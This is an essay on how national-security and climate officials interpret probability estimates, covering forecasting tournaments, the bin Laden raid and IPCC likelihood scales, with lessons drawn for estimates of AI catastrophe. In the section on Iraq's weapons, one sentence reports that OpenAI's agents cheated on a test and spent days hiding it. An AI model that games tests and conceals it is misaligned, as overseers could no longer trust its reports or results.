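Many analysts avoid numbers because they fear officials will trust them too much. Mark Lowenthal warns in a widely used intelligence textbook that a percentage conveys precision "that does not exist", and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Hinton's 10–20% is the kind of figure that worries these analysts, because it is a gut feeling that looks like the result of a calculation.

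Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, call this the "illusions of rigor" objection. They tested it and a related worry about analysts on 407 national security officials and 3,017 people recruited online. Most of the officials were military officers at about the rank of colonel, studying at two American military colleges.

In the first experiment, participants judged three proposed operations. In one scenario, ISIS was holding three American aid workers, and analysts thought it "likely" that they were in a particular compound in Syria. If they were there, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. There was an even chance that American soldiers would be hurt, and if the raid failed, ISIS would almost certainly kill the hostages. Other participants, chosen at random, read the same account with percentages instead of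 phrases, so that "likely" became 65%. The other two scenarios were a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Participants rated their support for acting, and for waiting to learn more, on seven-point scales.

If the objection is right, numbers should make readers support risky operations more, react more strongly to both good and bad odds, or see less need to wait for information. The experiment found none of these effects.

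| Participants | Scenarios | Change in support for acting when given numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All | –0.10 (could easily be chance) |
| 208 officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | –0.92 |
| 199 other officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | –0.81 |
| 1,458 online participants | All | –0.45 |
| 1,458 online participants | Hostage rescue, middling odds | –0.98 |

Numbers did not make officials more willing to take risks, and in at least one realistic case made them considerably less willing. Among the 208 officials, only the hostage scenario with middling odds showed a clear drop. One such result out of nine could be due to chance, but the other officials and the online participants reacted to that scenario in nearly the same way. Among the group of 199 officials, average support for delay also rose from 3.1 to 4.1.

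Friedman and colleagues could not explain why. Part of the reason may be that people can calculate a combined probability only from numbers. "Likely" and "very likely" both sound encouraging, but a 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of saving them if they are give only a 52% chance of success.

These results are somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to give officials numbers about AI, but they may not apply to every estimate. Every version of the hostage scenario included a warning that the analysts' judgments were subjective and rested on incomplete information, which a bare "20%" in a news story lacks. The analysts' estimates of the chance that the hostages were there ranged from 50% to 80%, so the experiment cannot show how officials react to a small chance of an enormous disaster.

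Caution could also work against AI regulation. In the experiment, a cautious official held back from a raid. If the proposal is a law to slow AI companies down, an official who reacts to numbers the same way would hold off on it and ask for more research.

### Overconfidence among the people who produce numbers

The 2017 study raised more concern about how numerical estimates affect analysts than about how they affect readers. In its second experiment, participants judged 35 statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, and the difference among online participants was 11%.

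Participants who used numbers made more extreme judgments. Officials' estimates averaged 26 percentage points from 50% when they used percentages and 19 points when they used phrases. One possible reason is that a person thinking in percentages starts at 100% and subtracts a little for doubt, ending at 90% or 95%, while "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80%.

The size of the gap depends on what number the scorer assigns to each phrase. Under two other reasonable sets of numbers, it shrank to 8% and 6% among officials. The least accurate participants accounted for most of the gap. Among those with better than median accuracy, numerical and verbal estimates were about equally accurate.

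Officials were overconfident whether they used numbers or phrases. Friedman later collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true about 57% of the time. In a smaller group that used phrases, statements called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 an official would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

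The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were asked about. Friedman gave some of them a statement and others its opposite, for example that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, or that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions the sums averaged 110%. Experts who are asked only for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe may therefore give answers that are a few points too high, and when the true figure is small, a few points could be most of the estimate. Researchers could easily check for this by asking half of the experts for the chance that no catastrophe will happen.

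Friedman also tested a remedy by having 689 officials spend about two minutes, before starting, reading that earlier participants had been badly overconfident. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not read this. The improvement is impressive for two minutes of reading, but it closed only about two fifths of the gap between the second group and a person who always answers 50%. Almost all of it came from officials becoming less certain rather than better at telling true statements from false ones.

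Friedman's advice does not transfer directly to AI. He suggests that officials who think something unlikely should treat its chance as closer to 40% than to 10%. That suits his surveys, in which a large share of the statements were true. It would be absurd for a large asteroid strike next year, and nobody knows whether AI extinction is more like the survey statements or the asteroid strike. His participants were also answering dozens of questions quickly, with nothing at stake. Experience in government, even at a senior level, does not make someone a good judge of probabilities, and that lesson does apply to AI, so an official who dismisses an AI researcher's 10% because it feels wrong is relying on an intuition with a poor record.

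### What officials do with statements of confidence

Officials respond to the basis for an estimate as well as the estimate itself. Friedman and Zeckhauser tested how 223 officials at the National War College respond to their three parts of analytic confidence. Each official read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel because of a reported terrorist plot. The experimenters varied the probability by 15 points, as well as whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed with each other, and whether further investigation could change their estimate.

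Disagreement among analysts and the prospect of learning more both reduced officials' support for acting, independently of the probability. Weak evidence seemed to reduce it too, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. In a separate online survey of 1,000 people, untrained participants could tell the three parts apart when making their own forecasts, so analysts should be able to report them separately.

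The officials' opinions about waiting are the most relevant to AI. When further work could change the estimate, officials favoured waiting whether or not the analysts disagreed (5.3 and 5.2 on a seven-point scale). When further work was unlikely to change it, support for waiting fell to 4.3 if the analysts mostly agreed, but only to 5.0 if they did not. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a sensible response to uncertainty. But if more study won't change the estimate, waiting because experts disagree gains nothing and may do great harm. AI researchers' estimates of existential risk differ widely, and more study may not bring them together soon, so officials who reason like those at the War College would keep waiting.

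Of the three scenarios, the air travel proposal most resembled a rule for AI companies, because it would have restricted the public to guard against a threat that might not be real. Its average support was only 2.7, compared with 4.9 for the hostage rescue. The scenarios differed in too many ways to show why, but people may be less willing to support precautionary restrictions than military operations.

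### The bin Laden raid

In spring 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might have been living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reconstructs the probabilities his advisers gave him. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden was 95% sure he was there. Most people at a key meeting in March were at about 80%, while Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, was at 60%. A few were at 40% or 30%. Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, put it at about 40%, according to Bob Woodward's reporting, quoted in Emptywheel's *Obama Took Big Risk in Deciding to Go after Bin Laden*.

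These advisers had all seen the same intelligence. Morell said the differences depended "more on your past experience", according to an account by the journalist Mark Bowden quoted in Hot Air's *Obama planned to try Bin Laden in federal court if he surrendered* (2012). Morell had worked on the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons and thought the evidence in that case had been "much stronger". Kompas (2011) reported that other doubters had been involved in operations that went wrong. Less than two years earlier, an informant whom the CIA expected to lead it to bin Laden's deputy had blown himself up at a base in Afghanistan, killing seven CIA employees. Counterterrorism officers, by contrast, had had a run of successes. The lowest estimate came from a "red team", a group of analysts whose job was to argue against the main view.

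Obama noticed the gap between the 95% and 60% estimates and asked about it, and Morell's explanation helped frame the decision. If both men had said "likely" or "very likely", the gap would have been less obvious.

Obama still found the numbers frustrating. "This is a flip of the coin," he told the meeting, and he later complained about "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Friedman and Zeckhauser interpret him as settling on about 50%, which they think was a mistake. If you draw a marble from one of two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%, and you cannot tell which is which, your chance of drawing red is 60%, the average of the two. By the same reasoning, if Obama found 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% equally plausible, he should have averaged them and reached 69%. He had good reason to go higher, because the 40% came from a red team that was supposed to be sceptical. Without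 it, the average is 78%.

The economist John Kay reads Obama's remark differently. In *The Point Of Probabilities*, he argues that Obama was accepting that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not stating a probability. Obama's complaint about disguised uncertainty supports that reading. But to order the raid, Obama still had to judge that the chance was good enough to risk the lives of the team and a crisis with Pakistan, whether or not he put a number on it.

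Averaging would have given Obama a better-reasoned estimate, but it probably wouldn't have changed his decision. Bowden reports in *The Hunt For 'Geronimo'* that Morell backed the raid at 60% and Obama approved it while calling the odds a coin flip. Evidently, neither man needed better odds than his own estimate to support the raid. The average would have mattered if Obama had wanted, say, a 65% chance before sending anyone in. Bin Laden was there, which favours 69% over 50%, but only weakly because it is a single outcome.

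Choosing a raid also meant that less depended on the estimate. A raid could establish who was inside, while a drone strike might have killed them without identifying them, as the 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *The President Considers* explains. More surveillance was a poor alternative because most ways of learning more also raised the risk that bin Laden would find out, according to Time's *How It Went Down*.

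An official is better served by an average together with the individual estimates and the reasons they differ. Friedman said in a KUNC interview, *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), that the clearest briefing would have given Obama one weighted average and a separate statement of confidence. That would have spared Obama from combining the numbers himself, but an average alone would have hidden the gap between the estimates, which led to his most useful question.

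### Iraq's weapons in 2002

The wording of the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which helped to make the case for invading Iraq, concealed its uncertainty. Analysts judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. In their work on analytic confidence, Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant that the claim was 90% likely to be true, or that nearly all analysts thought it was about 60% likely, but hardly anyone asked which was meant. The evidence was mostly circumstantial, and analysts had interpreted it in light of Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. Investigators found no such weapons after the invasion.

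A percentage alone would not have revealed how thin the evidence was either, because analysts who were sure of their conclusion would probably have written 90%. Morell later wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were, rather than reaching the wrong conclusion. The analysts also focused too much on one explanation for Iraq's imports of aluminium tubes, which they took as evidence that it was building centrifuges to enrich uranium. The State Department's analysts disputed this, and the tubes turned out to be for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests that analysts should have estimated the chance of each possible use side by side.

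Debates about AI would improve if experts who cite an incident as evidence of coming catastrophe said how likely each explanation of it is, and how much the risk would differ between them. For example, when OpenAI's agents spent days hiding that they had cheated on a test, they might have been pursuing goals of their own, or they might have learned in training that concealment earned higher scores.

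### Averaging estimates of AI catastrophe

The case for averaging the estimates of Obama's advisers depends on their having seen the same evidence. Suppose two analysts both start by giving a country a 5% chance of attacking its neighbour. One learns that the country has been secretly importing weapons and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns that its air force has held large unannounced exercises and raises the estimate to 40%. Friedman and Zeckhauser use this example to warn against choosing a figure between the two, because each analyst would go higher on hearing what the other knew. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the standard calculation puts the combined probability at 84%, far above the average of 35%.

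AI companies keep much of their evidence private. If employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have each become more worried because of different tests on unreleased models, averaging their estimates would understate the risk. If they have all become worried by reading the same essays, averaging is reasonable. Officials can find out which case is closer to the truth by asking each expert what evidence they have seen that the others have not.

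Estimates of AI catastrophe are also much further apart than the ones Obama heard from his advisers, whose highest figure was about three times their lowest. A plain average of 0.4%, 2% and Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% is 34%, and nearly all of that comes from Yampolskiy. The urn argument applies here only if an official finds all three equally plausible. An official who thinks Yampolskiy's figure has a 1% chance of being right, and divides the rest equally between the other two, should arrive at about 2%.

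## Forecasting tournaments inside intelligence agencies

When President Obama's advisers disagreed about bin Laden, he had no list of their past scores to help him decide whose estimates to trust. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, by Friedman and Zeckhauser, noted that American intelligence agencies did not systematically score their estimates, although they could have. Many people in the agencies disliked scoring and preferred to have critics review each analysis, according to *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, by Lehner, Michelson and Adelman.

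In the 2010s the agencies nevertheless paid for two large experiments in scored forecasting. One was a tournament, mostly for amateurs, and the other was a market for their own staff. Both produced good forecasts, but officials made almost no use of them.

### How the tournament worked

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, picked five university and industry teams to compete, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. IARPA wrote the questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date, or whether China's economy would grow faster than a given rate in a given quarter. Each question had to be precise enough for a judge to settle it afterwards.

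The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. Its volunteers entered percentages on a website and could revise them until the question closed. The team combined the forecasts, giving more weight to people with better Brier scores on earlier questions, and pushed the result away from 50%. For example, squaring the odds turns a combined forecast of 70% into 84%. This step, called extremizing, accounts for forecasters having separate pieces of evidence, like the two analysts in the earlier example whose average of 35% was far too low.

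The project randomly assigned some volunteers to work in teams and some to take an hour of training on base rates and common biases. The comparison group, untrained people working alone, had an average Brier score of 0.189, while trained teams scored 0.136, according to Friedman, Baker and colleagues in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. Superforecasters, the top 2% each year, scored 0.093. They generally stayed ahead in later years, so their lead was not mainly luck. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) also found individual skill surprisingly consistent over two years and 199 events.

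### What rounding to official words costs

Many analysts think world politics is too complicated for fine distinctions between probabilities. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 of the project's forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the official verbal category it fell in and calculated how much worse the Brier score became. For example, 71% falls within "likely" (55–80%), so it became 67.5%.

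Researchers tried the seven terms on the ODNI scale and two vaguer practices. Some reports give only a confidence level, which in effect sorts claims into three groups. Others say "we judge" or "we assess", from which a reader can infer little more than that the claim is probably true.

| Forecasters | Seven official terms | Three confidence levels | "We judge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
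| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained teams | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Using the official scale reduced most forecasters' accuracy very little. Vaguer expressions, such as the "high confidence" in the 2002 Iraq estimate, reduced it much more.

The superforecasters' losses from rounding look enormous partly because their scores were so low. A forecast of 2% for something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0004. Rounding it to 3% more than doubles the score, to 0.0009, but would rarely matter to someone planning for an election. For a catastrophe, the same rounding turns 0.4% into 3%, which adds less than 0.001 to the score but crosses the 1% threshold for the $10 billion safety measure and reverses the decision.

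When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below about 14% or above about 86% to the middle of those ranges, superforecasters became much less accurate. Other forecasters also became less accurate on average, but their scores improved slightly on the median question. So the difference between 2% and 7% from an ordinary forecaster often carried no information. Many estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are in that range, and few of the people who give them have shown that they can make such fine distinctions.

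Differences in method may explain why these results seem to conflict with the experiment in which officials who answered in percentages did worse than those who chose phrases. The officials were answering a quick survey, while the tournament forecasters worked on questions for months. Friedman and colleagues also rounded numbers that people had already given, so they could not test whether the same people would have forecast better in words. Training, teamwork and practice were all associated with more informative precision. Education and numeracy made almost no difference, which suggests that agencies could teach the skill to their existing staff.

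### The agencies' own market

In 2010 IARPA and an office under the Director of National Intelligence opened a prediction market on the agencies' classified network. Participants traded shares that paid out if an event happened, so a price of 60 on a share worth 100 implied a probability of about 60%. They traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that about 4,300 people made roughly 190,000 forecasts.

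Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the market with 41 of the agencies' best regarded reports. They turned statements in the reports into 99 forecasting questions and posted them on the market. Because the reports contained few numbers, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability they implied for each question. These estimates missed the outcome by 42 percentage points on average, and the market's forecasts missed by 30.

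The market's fresher news explains little of the gap. When the readers allowed for events since publication, the reports' average error fell only to 39 points. The market's lead was also smallest for the oldest reports, where fresh news should have helped it most.

Some of the reports' error came from their wording. On 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, readers' interpretations of the same report differed by 50 points or more.

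The reports were also easy to beat. Stastny and Lehner's counts imply that only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so giving every event an 18% chance would have produced a Brier score of about 0.15. A rough calculation from the same counts gives the market about 0.14 and the reports about 0.22. The market was therefore only slightly more accurate than a constant 18% forecast, though nobody knew that rate in advance. Of the 15 events the market put at around 70%, four happened.

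### Did amateurs beat analysts with secrets?

The tournament became famous for the claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. The Washington Post published a version of this claim in November 2013. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), the research consultancy Arb distinguished it from weaker claims that it thought sound, such as that good forecasters beat the public or simple statistical rules.

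The study that people usually cite for the 30% figure compared the agencies' market with the Good Judgment Project's combined forecast on 139 questions. The combined forecast was about 30% more accurate, but it drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters, as Oliver pointed out in a comment on Arb's review. The study's data also ran until May 2014, so a newspaper column published six months earlier can't have been based on it. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since said it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. It admitted that loose wording on its website had added to the confusion.

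The reason for the gap is also in dispute. The amateurs received $150 gift cards for a year's work. Analysts may have trusted information too much because it was secret. The most likely explanation is that the agencies combined forecasts using a market price, while the project used its weighting and extremizing formula. The project also ran its own market, where its amateurs did only slightly better than the analysts did on theirs. If the agencies had applied the formula to their analysts' forecasts, much of the 30% gap might have disappeared.

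The evidence therefore supports trusting a well-combined crowd. It gives an official much less reason to prefer one superforecaster's opinion to one analyst's.

### Why the market closed

One former participant told Samotin and colleagues that analysts had only ever cited the market in 10 to 20 finished reports. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, took charge of the market for a time and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside their job of developing new methods. Its funding ran out in 2020.

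Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the forecasting programmes, and sorted their answers into five kinds of obstacle.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no career reason to use the forecasts | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Not knowing how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
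| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

These percentages are weaker evidence of why this programme failed than they seem, because they come mainly from answers to a question about how to make future programmes last. Many of the interviewees also had ties to forecasting projects. Still, their accounts fit the market's history. One said that in government, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". Another suggested that middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. A third, an analyst, had assumed that the forecasters were bored colleagues "who did not have an actual job".

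That analyst hadn't weighed the market's record because he didn't know it had one worth weighing. We can therefore learn less from his case about how officials respond to a proven record than about how rarely they hear of one unless someone brings it to their attention.

Better publicity might not have been enough, because many of the questions were poorly suited to informing decisions. One interviewee said that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. That is often true, since both numbers may be on the same side of the threshold for acting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* similarly criticizes IARPA's tournaments for using questions that were easy to write and settle "at the expense of policy relevance". A forecast of whether North Korea will test a bomb by June is relevant to foreign policy, but an official considering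 sanctions needs two conditional forecasts, one with sanctions and one without.

The market also gave a price without an explanation. Only two interviewees raised lack of transparency as an obstacle, but when Samotin and colleagues asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most wanted to know how the method worked, and others asked who the forecasters were or what evidence they had. Stastny and Lehner's results show why explanations are useful. In 37 cases, readers moved their own estimates away from a report's conclusion after reading it, and in 32 of those cases they became more accurate, presumably because the report's analysis was better than its forecast. According to The Living Library, IARPA's next forecasting programme required participants to explain and defend their reasoning.

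Several interviewees thought a senior champion could solve most of these problems. If one powerful reader asked to see the crowd's forecast, analysts would have a reason to include it. Nobody has tested this directly, but the bin Laden decision is a suggestive comparison. Obama's advisers had no scored record, but their percentages bore on a decision he had to make, and Morell was there to explain why they differed. The market had a scored record, but its forecasts usually didn't bear on a pending decision, and there was usually nobody to explain them.

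### Cosmic Bazaar and later platforms

In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that sets standards for intelligence analysis, ran a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar. In its first year, from April 2020, about 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and elsewhere made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*. The forecasts covered subjects such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and the spread of covid. In 2023 Cosmic Bazaar began running identical questions on science and technology with INFER (2023), an American programme that is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

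Cosmic Bazaar has ended, despite having an official owner. The Cabinet Office (2024) was still looking for a supplier of crowd forecasting software in August 2024. Ingber reports in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* that Cosmic Bazaar's work may resume through the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank.

Other European platforms begin with what officials want to know. On Sweden's Glimt, members of the public forecast the answers to questions from Ukrainian officials. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German think tank, first holds workshops where officials discuss a strategic problem, such as the future of NATO's eastern flank, and choose signs to watch for. It then turns those signs into forecasting questions. Adam Siegel, whose company built the software for the American market, told Ingber that Glimt's forecasts go into some of Ukraine's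 intelligence analysis. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and a forecast can be used in an analysis without changing a decision. But if he is right, Glimt has gotten its forecasts into intelligence analysis, which the American market seldom managed despite having access to far more secret information.

### From months to decades

In Friedman and colleagues' data, forecasters made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. An estimate of AI catastrophe by 2050 covers a period more than a hundred times longer. Precise forecasts were more accurate than rounded ones at both the shorter and longer horizons in the tournament, but even the longer horizons were only months.

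Some of the forecasters' good habits, such as revising their views and drawing on many kinds of evidence, should carry over to AI catastrophe because they are useful for any question. But their training also taught them to start from a base rate, which AI catastrophe does not have.

The formula for combining forecasts carries over least well to AI catastrophe. It weights forecasters by their record on closed questions, and the right amount of extremizing depends on how much separate evidence they have. If a panel's combined estimate of AI catastrophe were 10%, squaring the odds, as in the earlier example, would cut it to 1.2%, almost down to the threshold for the safety measure. That would be right if the panel's members had each found independent reasons for thinking catastrophe unlikely, but badly wrong if they had all read the same essays. A few dozen closed questions on North Korea would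 show which adjustment worked better, but there are no closed questions on AI catastrophe.

A tournament could still score forecasts of nearer-term events, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts about automated AI research. But it could not score estimates of how much those events would raise the chance of catastrophe, so officials would have to judge those estimates by the reasoning behind them.

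## Climate projections and the officials who negotiate over them

Most climate projections run to 2100, so officials cannot wait to see whether they are right. Governments have based treaties on them anyway. The most influential projections come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body in which scientists write reports and governments endorse them. Officials help word the IPCC's main conclusions, whereas few American officials heard about the forecasts made on their intelligence agencies' prediction market.

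### How governments come to endorse a report

Teams of scientists write each IPCC report from published research, and thousands of other experts review the drafts. The IPCC has the scientists reply in writing to every comment on the first and second drafts, and later publishes the replies (IPCC, 2024). Governments also comment, then send delegates to a final meeting, described in *How does the IPCC approve reports?* (IPCC, 2024).

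At that meeting, delegates and authors go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line until the governments agree on it. A lead author of the IPCC's report on climate change and land recalls in ECO Magazine that 195 governments had five days, plus a reserve day, to settle about 40 pages. Governments also accept the full chapters, but without discussing them line by line.

This procedure makes the summary hard for officials to dismiss, because their own governments agreed to every sentence. The authors' job is to stop governments from adding anything the chapters don't support, but they have less power over what governments leave out. In one recent session, Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line stayed out, according to a journalist quoted in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final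 Text*. Readers therefore have good reason to believe what the summary says, but a point may be missing only because one government objected to it.

### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The IPCC's 2007 report on climate impacts gave a "very high" likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. In January 2010, the IPCC acknowledged that no sound research supported that date. Governments had not gone through the claim line by line because it was in one of the chapters, and expert reviewers had failed to get it removed.

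The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Later that year, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave authors new instructions that included key recommendations from the review. For each key finding, authors must now write a "traceable account" of the evidence, its quality and its consistency. An account for the 2035 date would have contained very little evidence.

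The IPCC responded to a loss of trust by letting outsiders examine its methods and making its reasoning easier to check. Both steps should improve warranted credibility, but their effect on officials is harder to judge. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, policymakers rated the credibility of projections from the IPCC's latest report at about 4.6 out of 7. Without a similar rating from before 2010, it is unclear whether their trust had fallen or recovered.

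### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

Mastrandrea and colleagues give authors seven terms for likelihood.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Unlike the ranges on the American intelligence scale, these overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

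IPCC authors rate confidence separately from likelihood, on a scale from "very low" to "very high". They base the rating on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the degree of agreement (low, medium or high). Evidence and agreement match two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's three parts of analytic confidence fairly well: reliability of evidence and range of reasonable opinion. The IPCC has no term for the third, responsiveness, so an official cannot tell from the rating whether a few more years of research would settle the matter.

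In the instructions, Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it.

Authors should generally give a likelihood only when they have high or very high confidence in the finding. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report that instead. Authors who followed this rule would probably not assign a likelihood to human extinction from AI. The rule would keep a poorly supported number from looking reliable. But an official deciding on the $10 billion safety measure in the earlier example needs to know whether the probability of catastrophe is above 1%, and can't learn that from "limited evidence, low agreement".

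### How the IPCC left out ice-sheet collapse

The glacier error embarrassed the IPCC because it overstated a danger. Leaving a danger out attracts less criticism, at least until the danger arrives.

Most of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold it in place. In 1978 John Mercer called the possible loss of those shelves in a warmer world a "threat of disaster". *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces how the IPCC dealt with rapid ice loss over the following decades.

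| Report | What the authors concluded about rapid ice loss by about 2100 |
|---|---|
| 1990 | "Unlikely" |
| 1995 | Likelihood "low", though lack of knowledge "limits the ability to quantify the risk" |
| 2001 | "Very unlikely" |
| 2007 | Not well enough understood to give a likelihood |
| 2013 | Could add up to "several tenths of a meter" to the likely range of sea-level rise |
| 2021 | Could add more than a metre if emissions are high |

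The first three reports left rapid ice loss out of their tables of projected sea-level rise. There was little evidence that a collapse was coming, and the reports concluded that it was improbable, although the 1995 report admitted in the same passage that too little was known to quantify the risk.

By 2007 scientists had observed changes in the ice that their models could not explain, and the IPCC declined to give a likelihood for sea level rise. Its projected totals excluded faster ice loss, but the summary's table mentioned this only in a column heading. Some experts thought it courageous to refuse a number that the science couldn't support. Others thought readers would be confused about what the remaining numbers covered.

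Later use of the 2013 report suggests that the worry about confusion was justified. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that turned the IPCC's 2013 projections into local advice without an IPCC author's help. Four of the five allowed for extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one gave the IPCC's warning as a reason.

Four of the five also misread the "likely" range. The IPCC meant that sea-level rise had about a two-thirds chance of falling within the range, but the regional authors took that chance to be 90%. If the remaining probability is split evenly above and below the range, the chance of sea-level rise exceeding the top of the range is about 17% under the IPCC's meaning and only 5% under the regional authors' reading.

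When models cannot represent a process well, researchers can ask experts for probabilities directly. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues did this for the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). For each ice sheet, the experts estimated how much snow would build up, how much meltwater would run off and how much ice would slide into the sea. They gave a middle value for each estimate, a low value that they thought the truth had a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they thought it had a 5% chance of exceeding. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* explains that the experts also answered "seed questions", which the researchers used to test their judgment and decide how much weight to give each expert.

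The combined answers implied at least a 5% chance that the sea would rise more than two metres by 2100 if the world warmed by 5°C. Two metres is more than twice the upper value in the IPCC's 2013 report, though the figures are not quite comparable because the IPCC's was the top of its "likely" range, which left about a 17% chance of a higher rise. But Willy Aspinall, one of the researchers, warned in a University of Bristol announcement that looking only at the likely range would lead to "a poor evaluation of the true risks".

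Seed questions provide a limited track record, but they cannot test an expert's knowledge of a collapse that nobody has observed. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* reports that estimates of Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise also vary considerably with how researchers interpret experts' answers, especially at the extremes, which matter most to someone building a flood barrier. De Vries and van de Wal proposed a different way of combining the judgments in an earlier survey of ice experts, and Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*.

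In 2021 the IPCC reported estimates from the 2019 expert elicitation without fully endorsing them. Beside its medium-confidence projections of sea-level rise, it printed a low-confidence one that drew on the elicitation and on a model of collapsing ice cliffs. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* lists the results. With high emissions, the medium-confidence range for 2100 is 0.55 to 0.90 metres. The low-confidence projection reaches 1.61 metres, partly because it assumes even higher emissions.

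The IPCC had also advised in 2019 that planners who can adapt cheaply often prefer the "likely" range, while those deciding on critical infrastructure consider higher values too. Kopp and colleagues, several of whom worked on the IPCC's reports, say researchers still need to study whether the new presentation works better.

Experts don't understand human extinction from AI well enough to model it, as was the case with ice-sheet collapse in 1995. An assessment limited to what they agree on would probably leave extinction out or call it unlikely.

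### What readers take the words to mean

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability terms. They showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and asked what probability the authors meant. Some volunteers saw only the words, others could click a button to look up the official scale, and the rest saw the numbers next to the words in each sentence.

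| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median answer without numbers in the sentence | Median answer with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted the terms at both ends of the scale as less extreme than their official definitions. A quarter of them thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Putting numbers in the sentence cut the share of answers outside the official range from 53% to 41%, while the button helped only slightly.

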